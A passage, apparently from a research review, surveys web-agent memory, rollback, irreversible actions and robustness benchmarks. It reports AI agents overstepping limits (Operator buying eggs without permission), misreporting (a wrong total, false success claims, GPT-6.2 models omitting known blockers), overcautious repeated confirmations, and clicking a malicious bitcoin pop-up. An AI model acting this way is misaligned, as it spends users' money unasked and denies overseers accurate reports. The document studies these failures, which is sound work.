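| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank scored 4.6 to 8.3 points higher than an agent with no memory. AWM had a large gain with GPT-4 but almost none with the two stronger models.

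To measure the effect of learning from failures, Ouyang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. The agent completed 39.0% of them without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Most of the gain came from successes, and the failures added about six solved tasks. When the researchers added failed runs to AWM, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. AWM is instructed to extract routines to follow, so it can turn a failed run into an example to imitate.

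### Less benefit with newer models

Hajimiri and colleagues compared a plain agent with three memory methods, AWM, ReasoningBank and ASI. ASI stores routines as Python functions. The table gives success rates (%) on 655 WebArena tasks, averaged over three runs. The memory methods had 10 steps per task and the plain agent had 15.

| Model | AWM | ReasoningBank | ASI | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
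| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 24.6 | 29.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.0 | 37.0 | 40.2 | 42.1 |

The extra steps usually took fewer tokens than the memory. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent used about 74,000 tokens per task and AWM used 99,000, because extracting and reading routines also takes tokens. The extra steps don't fully explain the result, because plain Gemini 3 Flash scored 41.4% with the same 10 steps as the memory methods, and none of the three methods improved on that.

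Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already have many of the planning and navigation skills that these methods were meant to supply. They also found the largest drops in performance with GPT-5.4 mini, perhaps because a weaker model writes poorer lessons and is worse at ignoring them. In a few cases, agents with memory matched the plain agent, such as AWM on forum tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and ReasoningBank on WorkArena's office tasks with Qwen.

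All three methods learn during the test, so extracting routines adds computation to every task. A company that runs the same few tasks thousands of times could extract the routines once and reuse them.

### WebXSkill: routines that run by themselves

A routine saves more model calls if the harness can run it from start to finish. Wang, Mao and colleagues tried this by turning AWM's routines into extra actions, but the agent used them in only 18.5% of tasks. They also point out that when booking a flight, typing a city opens a list of airports, and a fixed sequence has to choose from that list without having observed it.

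*WEBXSKILL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each routine two forms, a program the harness can run and a written explanation of every step. In grounded mode, the agent calls a routine, such as a product search for "laptop", as it would any other action, and the harness does all the clicking and typing. In guided mode, the agent reads the explanation and carries out the steps itself, so it can adapt if the page differs.

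The researchers extracted 591 routines for WebArena's sites from 2,500 runs on artificial tasks. They ran each routine in a test environment and discarded those that failed. They also linked each routine to the kinds of page where it applies, so an agent on a checkout page doesn't receive instructions for product searches.

On 154 WebArena tasks, GPT-5 completed 59.7% without routines, 69.5% in grounded mode and 68.8% in guided mode. The open model Qwen3.5-122B rose from 45.5% to 48.7% in grounded mode and 53.9% in guided mode. It gained less in grounded mode because it was worse at recovering when a program failed partway. Unlike Hajimiri and colleagues' results, these show a clear gain for a fairly recent model. Preparing and testing the routines in advance may explain the difference, although the models, tasks and step limits also differ.

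Wang, Wu and colleagues inspected all the failures in grounded mode, about 47 tasks. In 38%, the routine ran correctly and the agent made a mistake afterwards. In another 36%, the agent used no routine at all. The most common failure was a wrong final answer after the agent had carried out the procedure correctly. Better routines would not have prevented most of these failures, because the agent also has to recognise when a routine applies and read the resulting page correctly.

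### WebNavigator: a map of the site

Memory can also record where things are on a site. *WebNavigator* (2026) starts with a program that explores a website without a language model, clicking links, menus and other controls from the home page onward. A block list keeps the program away from hazardous actions. The program saves each page it finds and the clicks that lead from one page to another.

The agent describes the page it needs, for example as the "page to edit product information". The software finds up to 30 saved screenshots that match the description, and a model chooses one. The software then calculates the shortest route to that page and performs the clicks.

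In one WebArena task, an agent must find the route from Allentown, Pennsylvania, to the home of a customer named Amanda Kim. It first has to look up her city in the shop's administration pages, then use the map site. A step-by-step agent stopped too early, while WebNavigator's agent went straight to the customer page, read the city and switched to the map.

With GPT-4o, WebNavigator completed 49.9% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 42.9% for AgentOccam on the same model. On tasks that involve several sites, the rates were 50.0% and 25.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebNavigator's success rate on these multi-site tasks fell from 72.9% to 54.2% when the agent went to the closest match instead of choosing among the 30 candidates.

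The remaining failures resemble WebXSkill's. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.7% of failures came after the agent had reached the right page, for example because it missed a requirement or gave a wrong answer. Only 12.4% came from choosing the wrong page or finding none. *WebNavigator* attributes most of the rest to faulty tasks or site problems. A map would therefore do little to prevent errors like Operator's wrong model years.

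### When the site changes

A stored routine describes a site as it was when the agent learned it. Some of AWM's routines include the numbers that the harness assigned to page elements, such as 311 for GitLab's "Contributors" link. If the number is now wrong, an agent that reads the routine as advice can notice, but a program that runs the routine may click the wrong element.

Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, tested learned routines on 355 tasks across GitLab, the shop system Magento and the publishing system WordPress. They kept each task the same and changed the site in three ways:

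- They used a different version or theme, which moved pages and menus.
- They altered the layout and the page code that identifies buttons and fields.
- They added pop-up windows that blocked clicks until the agent dealt with them.

These changes lowered success rates, increased the number of steps and made more routines fail. Pop-ups had the worst effect. Even a routine that describes the site correctly can fail because it has no step for closing an unexpected window. Updating the stored routines would not solve this, since a pop-up can appear at any point. Chen and colleagues got better results by leaving the routines unchanged and having the agent check which of its possible next actions the current page allowed.

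General advice should stay useful longer than exact click sequences. *DRIVE* (2026) recommends storing the two separately, because a site redesign can break a procedure while the strategy behind it remains valid. WebXSkill provides some evidence for this. When GPT-5 received only written guidance from WebArena's sites, it completed 85.1% of tasks on WebVoyager's live sites, compared with 71.9% without routines. With guidance extracted for the live sites themselves, it completed 82.7%. Much of the benefit seems to come from general guidance that isn't specific to one site.

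### When the judge approves a failed run

An agent that learns while working relies on an LLM judge, which often makes mistakes. The judge in ReasoningBank was right on 72.7% of the shopping runs. Suppose the agent succeeds on 40% of tasks and the judge is right 73% of the time on both successes and failures. The judge then approves 29.2% of all runs correctly and 16.2% wrongly, so more than a third of the approved runs are failures. If the agent learns from a run that ignored a price limit, it may ignore price limits in later tasks too.

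Ouyang and colleagues found that the judge's errors did surprisingly little harm. They replaced the judge with correct labels and reversed a chosen share of them at random. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were right, and highest when all were right. However, real judges don't err at random. A judge that tends to overlook missing filters will approve the same mistake repeatedly, which is probably worse than the same number of unrelated errors.

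*Reflexion*'s programming experiments show that false approvals can matter. The agent wrote its own tests to decide whether a program was finished. On one set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and the method raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On another set, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Bad routines also do more damage when the harness runs them automatically. Without the check that each routine works, WebXSkill's success rate fell from 69.5% to 55.2%, below the 59.7% that GPT-5 achieved with no routines. ReasoningBank's agent had more protection because it was instructed to consider whether each lesson was relevant before acting. Testing a routine before storing it is a stronger safeguard, but it requires a safe place to run the routine, since testing one that pays invoices on a live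 site would pay a real invoice.

### When test tasks resemble each other

Many WebArena tasks come from shared templates, so an agent may meet nearly the same task several times with a different product or name. Remembering the first one then helps a great deal with the others. To check this, Wang, Mao and colleagues kept one task from each group of similar ones, 197 in all. AWM completed 33.2% of these, and the agent without routines completed 20.5%. The gain was 12.7 points, compared with 20.5 points on the full set. Repeated templates may explain the difference, although the smaller set also gave the agent fewer tasks to learn from.

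WebXSkill passed a similar check. The researchers removed 196 source runs that closely resembled test tasks and rebuilt the collection of routines. GPT-5's success rate fell by only 0.7 points, or about one task.

Both checks used the same websites for learning and testing. Evidence from less similar tasks is weaker. On WebArena's 29 multi-site tasks, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 10.3% to 13.8%, a gain of only one task. AWM lowered the rate from 10.3% to 3.4%. On Mind2Web tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website, ReasoningBank raised the share of tasks with every step correct from 1.0% to 1.6%.

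Repetition in a test can be realistic. A tested routine could help an agent working for someone who files nearly the same expense claim on the same site every month. But a published gain on WebArena is a poor guide to how much the routines would help someone who books a hotel on a different site each year.

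## WebRollback: going back, and actions that cannot be undone

An agent that clicks the wrong link, or follows a stored routine that no longer fits the site, can end up several pages away from where it needs to be. Most web agents can then only carry on or go back one page at a time. *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes WebRollback, an agent that can return to any earlier page in one step. Agent-E could also return to a saved address, but WebRollback considers going back after every action.

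### How WebRollback decides to go back

Suppose an agent booking the Lisbon hotel opens a "Deals" page and then a city guide, neither of which lets it enter dates. WebRollback would handle this as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action, here opening the city guide, and the harness carries it out.
2. The model compares the pages before and after the action. It notes any useful details, scores the action from 1 to 5, and chooses either to continue or to go back.
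3. If it chooses to go back, the model receives a list of all earlier steps and picks one to return to, here the home page. It also writes a lesson, such as that the deals pages have no date search.
4. The harness opens the address it saved for that step and removes the later steps from the agent's record.
5. The agent continues with the lesson and a list of the actions it has already tried from that page.

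The instructions tell the model to go back only when it is sure that the current page won't help complete the task, because a useful page may show no progress at first. The method works only if the model detects an error, and a page with a wrong filter can look normal.

Zhang and colleagues compared WebRollback with the same agent without it, and with a form of tree search that always continues from the highest-scoring page. The table shows success rates in percent.

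| Model and test | No rollback | Tree search | WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1 | 39.8 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9 | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5 | 23.8 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o, 100 sampled tasks | 38.5 | 32.8 | 43.5 |

The gains are small, and some could be chance. Mind2Web-Live had only 42 usable tasks, so a three-point difference there is one or two tasks. But WebRollback came first in every row, and also with two smaller models the researchers had trained. It helped more when the agent had more steps. The main tests allowed 16 steps, and with a limit of 8, all three methods performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues did not test rollback without the written lessons, so some of the gain may come from the lessons alone.

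### Tree search: trying several paths

Tree search is the older and more expensive method. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, had an agent try out several actions before committing to any of them:

1. A model rates the current page 20 times as a success (1), on the way to success (0.5) or a failure (0). The average is the page's score.
2. The agent's model suggests 20 next actions. The harness keeps the five most frequent, tries each one and adds the resulting pages to a list.
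3. The harness returns to a page on the list, choosing one that it reached from a high-scoring page, and repeats the first two steps from there.
4. The search ends when a page scores high enough or the harness has explored 20 pages. The agent then moves to the best page it found.

If two ratings are successes, eight are on the way and ten are failures, the page scores (2 + 8 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.3.

With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a related test whose tasks involve images. Search could require up to 20 times as many model calls. The quality of the scores limited the gain. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 37.0% with it, and 43.5% when the test's own grader supplied the scores. These results are old, and even in 2024 AgentOccam completed 43.1% of WebArena's tasks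 without search.

WebRollback follows one path until it has a reason to leave it. With Llama on WebVoyager, it switched paths 3.2 times per task, compared with 5.3 for tree search. Zhang and colleagues explain that a page halfway through a task often scores low because nothing on it yet shows that the task will succeed. Tree search may therefore abandon a path that was going well.

### What the Back button leaves behind

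Going back can restore the page address, the state of the site, or the agent's own record. Suppose the user wants one black kettle, but the agent adds a blue one to the cart. It opens the cart, notices the error and presses Back. The browser returns to the product page, but the shop's server still has the blue kettle in the cart. If the agent now adds the black one and checks out, the user gets both.

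| Method | Page address | Contents of the cart | Agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back button | Restored | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| WebRollback | Restored | Unchanged | Shortened, with a lesson added |
| Tree search on a test site | Restored | Restored if the reset covers the cart | Separate for each path |

WebRollback could make this mistake harder to fix. It removes from the record the step in which the agent added the blue kettle, but the kettle stays in the cart. Unless the lesson mentions the kettle, the agent has no reason to check for it. Deleting it from the cart is a better repair and needs no rollback.

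Koh and colleagues found that the browser's Back action could lose typed text and the scroll position. To return to a page, their harness instead reset the test environment, which cannot be done with a live shop, and repeated all the actions that had led to that page.

WebRollback's gains are still plausible because most of its test tasks involved finding information, which leaves little on the site to undo. Zhang and colleagues also left out sites they could not reach reliably, including Amazon and Booking.com, where carts and bookings would have mattered more.

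### AgentRewind: restoring the record and the files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a harness can restore nearly everything the agent has changed. Its agents do engineering work on a computer rather than operating websites. The system saves the agent's record and the files in its workspace at every model decision. When an agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes notes on the failed attempt. The system then restores the record and the files from that point and adds the notes.

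In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomy files and then build a catalogue, without altering six deliberately damaged test files. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that could not go back tried to recreate the damaged files but got their contents wrong. Another agent started over with notes from its earlier attempts. Restarting restored the files but discarded its repairs, and it failed 26 times. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the catalogue program ran, so it kept the repairs and recovered the files. It then used the correct setting and finished the task.

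The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on 82 engineering tasks when Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the record | 65.9% |
| Without notes on the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the record but not the files was much worse than never going back. It leaves the agent working from a record that no longer matches its surroundings. Keeping notes on failed attempts also matters, because an agent that forgets one can easily repeat it.

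The full gain of 25.6 points probably overstates how much rewinding would help elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues built this test themselves, and after each failed submission it told the agent about the first requirement it had not met. A web agent rarely gets such clear evidence of a mistake. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing test of command-line work, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, and most of the lasting changes a web agent makes are on someone else's server.

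### TESSARA: undoing changes through the page

An agent can sometimes undo a change by using the page's own controls, for example by closing a dialog or clearing a filter. When a step keeps failing, TESSARA, a system that writes scripts for testing websites, uses such controls to go back one step and makes a new plan from there. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as reversible if a limited number of further actions can return the page to an equivalent state without lasting side effects. It treats submitting, saving, sending, deleting and paying as irreversible by default.

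TESSARA tried to go back 1,118 times, and about 77% of the attempts succeeded.

| Action that TESSARA went back from | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 94 | 90% |
| Clicking links, tabs and menus | 422 | 88% |
| Typing or selecting before submission | 221 | 82% |
| Opening a menu by hovering | 165 | 76% |
| Steps that combine several actions | 114 | 52% |
| Submitting or confirming a form | 102 | 41% |

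Nearly half of the attempts followed a scroll or a navigation click, where there is little to undo. The 102 attempts after a submission are surprising, because TESSARA is supposed to make a completely new plan when it reaches an irreversible action. Some of those submissions may have been harmless, such as search forms.

Test scripts are an easier setting than a user's errand. A script can start again from a reset site, so a failed attempt leaves nothing behind. When a script cannot find a button, the software reports an error at that step, but an agent that sets the wrong filter gets no error. A script also counted as successful if it could merely continue. On WebVoyager, 78.2% of TESSARA's scripts ran to the end, but only 59.3% also ended in a state that matched the goal.

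Going back is not always the right response to a failed action. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that first checks how much the screen has changed. If it has barely changed, there is nothing to undo, so the agent retries the action, specifying the target differently. If the action led to the wrong screen, the agent goes back and temporarily bars itself from repeating that action.

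### When Operator bought the eggs

WebRollback judges an action only after carrying it out, which is too late for a payment or a sent message. Before releasing Operator in January 2025, the company tested the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe:

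- It sent an email to the wrong person.
- It wrongly removed labels from many emails at once, in two separate tasks.
- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

Whether a mistake is reversible can depend on when the user finds it. For example, the wrong date on a medication reminder is easy to change before the dose is due, but changing it afterwards is useless.

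The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) recounts how Operator spent a columnist's money without permission a few weeks after the release. The columnist asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery and logged it in to grocery services that had the columnist's credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and the columnist allowed it to add more eggs there to check the final price. Operator instead switched to Instacart, and the columnist walked away from the computer.

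The columnist then learned from a credit card app alert that Operator had made a purchase. It had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68. The columnist had given it permission to add eggs to a cart, which may have made the request less clear, but had not given it permission to buy anything.

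OpenAI told the columnist that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was investigating why Operator sometimes failed to ask for confirmation. It said it had begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the agent should ask the user.

### Asking before acting

Operator already had a rule against such purchases. Its instructions, which Willison reproduces in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, required it to ask the user before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message. It was not supposed to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart. This distinction is sensible because a user can still empty a cart.

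It is hard to get the model to follow the rule every time. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, so it could still place a grocery order without approval. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor asked for confirmation in 91.0% of required cases overall and 100% of those involving financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the evaluation.

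These figures count only missed confirmations, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% despite being tedious to use. The newsletter thezvi noted that Operator often asked for verification or clarification, sometimes several times in one task, which reduced the time it saved. The Washington Post's columnist also found its constant pauses for logins and other information to be one of its biggest limitations. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page, so the user could not leave it to work alone.

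Users who get too many requests could also start approving them without reading. Even a careful user can approve a mistake if the request describes the action wrongly. If Operator had asked for permission to spend $19.68 on eggs, the columnist might have agreed and still paid $31.43. Before the agent books the Lisbon hotel, the user needs to see the price and cancellation terms as they appear on the final booking page, because the agent's summary may repeat the error that the confirmation should catch.

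A harness can also block some actions. For tree search, which tries actions to find out where they lead, Koh and colleagues suggest fixed rules for pages known to be off limits, or a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive. Fixed rules are more dependable but require someone to know the site in advance. A ban on purchases won't work for an agent that has been asked to buy something, so that agent still needs confirmation.

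### Paying twice

Rollback can itself cause an irreversible mistake. Restoring an agent to a point before a payment does not reverse the payment at the bank. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that the restored agent can lose its record of the payment and pay again, even though the user approved only one.

One remedy is to give each payment an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries it, so the payment service can detect the duplicate. A web agent that clicks through a checkout page usually cannot control this identifier. Its harness could instead keep a list of completed purchases and sent messages, and preserve that list during rollback. If it is unclear whether an action went through, for example because the browser crashed just after the agent pressed "Book", the agent should check the account's bookings before pressing it again.

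Research has paid little attention to this problem. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any form of rollback, which included restoring an agent's stored information, repairing a partly finished workflow, and undoing outside effects such as payments. Ding and colleagues think almost certainly fewer than 27 dealt with undoing outside effects.

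## WAREX: what agents do when the website or network fails

Going back helps an agent that has made a mistake, but sometimes a page fails to load through no fault of the agent. Access problems caused about half of the failed Online-Mind2Web runs that Yang and colleagues reviewed. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) describes a Microsoft tool that causes such failures on purpose. Errors that most people would try to fix by reloading the page cut three agents' success rates by 28% to 95%.

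### How WAREX inserts a fault

WAREX is a proxy, a program that relays everything the agent's browser and the website send each other. During the Lisbon hotel booking, it might work like this:

1. The browser requests the results page. The testers have set it to trust WAREX's security certificate, so WAREX can decrypt the request.
2. WAREX compares the address with its rules. Each rule specifies a fault and when it should occur, such as the first time the agent opens the results page.
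3. If no rule applies, WAREX passes the site's reply to the browser unchanged.
4. If a rule applies, WAREX delays the reply, replaces it with an error page, or adds something to it, such as a pop-up.
5. The agent observes the altered page and chooses its next action.

The task, the website, the agent's code and the grader all stay the same. The proxy did not lower success rates when it inserted no faults, although it made runs about 10% slower.

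WAREX simulated a network error by waiting ten seconds and then showing an error page. It simulated a server error by showing the page that a site returns when its own software fails. It also delayed JavaScript, the code that makes a page's buttons and menus work, by ten seconds. The page appeared, but some images or buttons were missing or didn't work.

### How far success fell

Kara and colleagues tested three agents, each on a different benchmark and all using GPT-4o. SteP attempted 660 WebArena tasks, and WebVoyager's own agent attempted that benchmark's 643 tasks on live sites. REAL's demonstration agent attempted 112 tasks on the benchmark's copies of sites such as Amazon and Uber. The researchers then repeated the tests after also instructing the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table shows success rates in percent.

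| Test | No fault | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42 | 2 | 41 | 30 | 41 |

Network errors reduced task success the most on every benchmark. Each agent ran on only one benchmark, so the differences between rows could come from the agents or the websites. The REAL figures are also based on few tasks, because the agent solved only 19 when there were no network or website faults.

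Delaying JavaScript had little effect on WebVoyager's live sites, which load many scripts. WebArena and REAL load fewer, so each delay disrupted more of the page. The software that controls the browser may also have mattered. The agents on WebArena and REAL used Playwright and got worse with delays of more than five seconds, while WebVoyager's agent used Selenium and got worse only with delays of more than 30 seconds.

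### Giving up, leaving and reloading

On WebArena, the agent mostly gave up. It averaged 12.6 steps per task when there were no faults, but only about three after either kind of error. After network errors, it often immediately reported that the task was infeasible.

WebVoyager's harness sends its agent to Google when the agent meets an error or a CAPTCHA. This worked fairly well after server errors but did not work after network errors. Kara and colleagues suggest that the agent concluded that the connection was down and reported the task as infeasible. But the runs with network errors averaged 24 steps, compared with 17 without faults, so the agent seems to have tried for a long time before it failed.

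How often agents reloaded pages depended on the model. When JavaScript loaded late on REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times across the 112 tasks, the open model Qwen2.5-VL 37 times, and the smaller GPT-OSS 15 times. GPT-OSS works only from text, so it could not detect that a page looked broken.

The instruction to refresh restored WebVoyager's success rate almost completely. It also told the agent not to use Google after an error, so part of the gain may come from avoiding those searches. (For server errors, the paper's text gives a gain of only 0.25%, which conflicts with the rise from 30% to 41% in its results.) On WebArena, the instruction recovered about 40% of the loss from network errors and half of the loss from server errors, but many runs still ended early.

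On REAL, the instruction made the agent more persistent but hardly more successful. After network errors, its runs grew from 6 steps to 19, yet it solved four tasks, down from five. Models also varied widely in how they followed the instruction. Across all tasks, GPT-OSS reloaded the page 42 times after network errors and Qwen2.5-VL only twice, although both reloaded often after server errors.

A harness could detect an error code and reload the page without relying on the model to do it. Kara and colleagues did not test this, but it seems safer for pages that the agent is only reading.

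### Accepting free bitcoin

Agents typically closed harmless pop-ups, so Kara and colleagues tried a malicious one on REAL. The pop-up offered free bitcoin and had a large green button that led to a prank website. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks, GPT-OSS in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97.

WAREX considered it best to stop immediately and report the task as infeasible. Qwen2.5-VL did so in 15 tasks, and the other two models each did so in two or three. Many other runs, including 88 of GPT-4o's, ended with such a report only after the agent had reached the prank site. In the remaining runs, the agent continued its task there. For example, one agent with a shopping task typed "laptop" into the prank site's search box.

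### StressWeb: newer models and subtler disturbances

GPT-4o was already an old model when Kara and colleagues used it. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mostly newer models on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. Each model attempted every task once on the normal site and once under each of six disturbances. The table shows the average partial score, the percentage of checkpoints the agents passed.

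| Condition | What changes | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9 |
| Cluttered code | The page code contains split text and hidden decoy elements | 49.8 |
| Random failures | A click or text entry has a 35% chance of doing nothing | 46.1 |
| Distorted layout | Elements change size, rotate or move | 45.8 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0 |
| Double-click, with a notice | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3 |
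| Double-click, no notice | The same, but a single click only selects the item | 26.2 |

Graduate students completed every task in every condition. They needed 7.0 steps on the clean sites and 10.3 with random failures. Repeating each failed action until it worked would take about 7 / 0.65, or 10.8 steps, so they probably did little more than retry failed actions.

The agents retried when a button needed a double click, which was the wrong response. In 96% of runs without a notice, the agent immediately repeated an action at least once, and one agent did so 92 times. The harness may cause some of the difficulty, because the published examples in the agents' instructions cover clicking and typing but not double-clicking.

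Stronger models did not consistently lose less. The table compares each model's clean score with its average over the six disturbances.

| Model | Clean | Disturbed | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 48.2 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 46.3 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 41.3 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 39.4 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 52.7 | 38.3 | 73% |
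| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 33.3 | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 34.6 | 80% |

The two models with the best clean scores kept 78% of those scores, while Haiku, with the worst, kept 80%. Haiku's share may be too high, because Bai and colleagues elsewhere give 46.7% as the lowest clean score. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models, kept one of the smallest shares. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 gained the most from the notice about double-clicking, each scoring about ten points higher with it.

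The losses from random failures and pop-ups in StressWeb appear smaller than those in WAREX, but this doesn't show that newer models cope better, because StressWeb gives credit for partly finished tasks and its disturbances rarely replace a whole page. StressWeb lets researchers adjust the strength of each disturbance but reports results for only one moderate level, so it is unclear how quickly performance falls as disturbances get stronger. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

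### What agents tell the user

An agent can still report a fault it can't get past. The agent that gave up early on WebArena was too pessimistic, but a user who received its report would at least know the task was unfinished.

False claims of success are more harmful, and they were common in StressWeb. Agents overstated their success even on the clean sites. When buttons needed a double click, they claimed to have completed up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they had. At that ratio, at least four in five of the claims were false.

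Newer models can have this problem too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Its overview also reports that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles", according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

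An instruction to mention known obstacles can help when the model has noticed one and left it out, but not when the agent believes the task is complete, which may have happened in many of the StressWeb runs.

A small experiment that a developer posted on a forum in 2026 suggests that agents report obvious failures more accurately than subtle ones. The developer tested two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, running each model 20 times on each of four simple tasks, such as logging in to a practice site. A program checked the page after every run. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent claimed success but the check did not confirm it, and the agents never reported a failure.

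In a separate test, the developer ended the login session partway through the task and reloaded the page. In 18 of 20 runs, Mistral Small detected that the login form had come back and reported the problem.

This evidence is weak. The session test covered one model and one kind of fault, and the false claims came from other tasks, so visibility was not the only difference between the cases. The developer also built the software, ran the tests and checked the results alone, and found several measurement errors. Still, the pattern matches that of Agent-E, which usually reported technical obstacles but did not notice when it had overlooked a requirement.

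### Why inserted faults are a limited guide to recovery

An error page appears immediately and is easy to recognize. When an agent searches for hotels in June instead of May, the site returns a normal results page, and the agent has to compare it with the request to find the mistake. Good results with WAREX would therefore not show that an agent can notice its own errors.

A failed page load is also simpler to repair than an agent's own mistake. The agent's plan and earlier choices are still correct, so it can reload and continue. If it chose the wrong month, it has to find that step and redo everything that depended on it. Its record also contains its reasons for the wrong choice, which may make the choice look right when it checks.

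Reloading won't solve every outside fault either. It rarely removes a CAPTCHA or a block on automated visitors, and it can cause a double booking if the error appears just after the agent has pressed "Book". WAREX could test this case because it can alter a site's reply after the site has handled the request, but Kara and colleagues do not report such a test.

StressWeb's test in which a button needs a double click, but the page doesn't say so, comes closer to an agent's own mistake. The agent wrongly assumes that one click is enough, and the page shows a selected item rather than an error message. Agents scored lowest in this condition, which suggests that tests with obvious faults make recovery look easier than it is. But few real websites require a double click, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how agents perform in everyday use.

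## CUA-Recovery: whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes

An agent's own mistake can look like progress, while a fault inserted from outside is usually visible immediately. To test recovery from real mistakes, Hu and colleagues collected failed runs from six agents, traced each failure to its root-cause error, and returned the task to the same agent up to 25 steps after that error, without warning it. The agents noticed something was wrong in 7.8% to 44.0% of cases, depending on the agent and the delay. No agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each.

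### A salad order that failed at step 3

In one task, the user asks for his usual order from the salad chain Sweetgreen, so the agent has to find out what he usually orders. At step 3, the open model Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history. It did not notice this mistake, and its next 40 steps relied on it. The error became clear only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had completed the task.

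Step 3 is the root-cause error, meaning the earliest wrong step that the agent never undid and without which the task could still have succeeded. By step 43 the error was hard to trace because the harness sent only the 20 latest screenshots, which no longer included the one from step 3. Hu and colleagues had trained a smaller model for recovery, and when it took over at step 3, it noticed the error and recovered.

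### From failed runs to test cases

The tasks take place on a simulated computer belonging to a fictional office manager. Its browser gives access to 17 web applications, including email, a calendar, a bank and a food delivery service. Four of the six agents can also use a command line. The applications come from MyPCBench, whose tasks take a capable agent 20 to 45 steps. Hu and colleagues joined these tasks into longer workflows in which an agent has to use earlier steps to find a value that the original instructions supplied. A typical workflow combines three of the original tasks and takes an efficient agent 85 to 150 steps.

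Before any agent attempted a workflow, a program worked out the correct value at every stage. The researchers could then find where a run went wrong without planting errors themselves. They produced the test cases as follows:

1. Six agents attempt the workflows, and 619 of their runs fail.
2. A program compares each failed run with the correct values to find the root-cause error, and people check the result.
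3. Experts repair any unrelated mistakes before that point, so that only one error remains.
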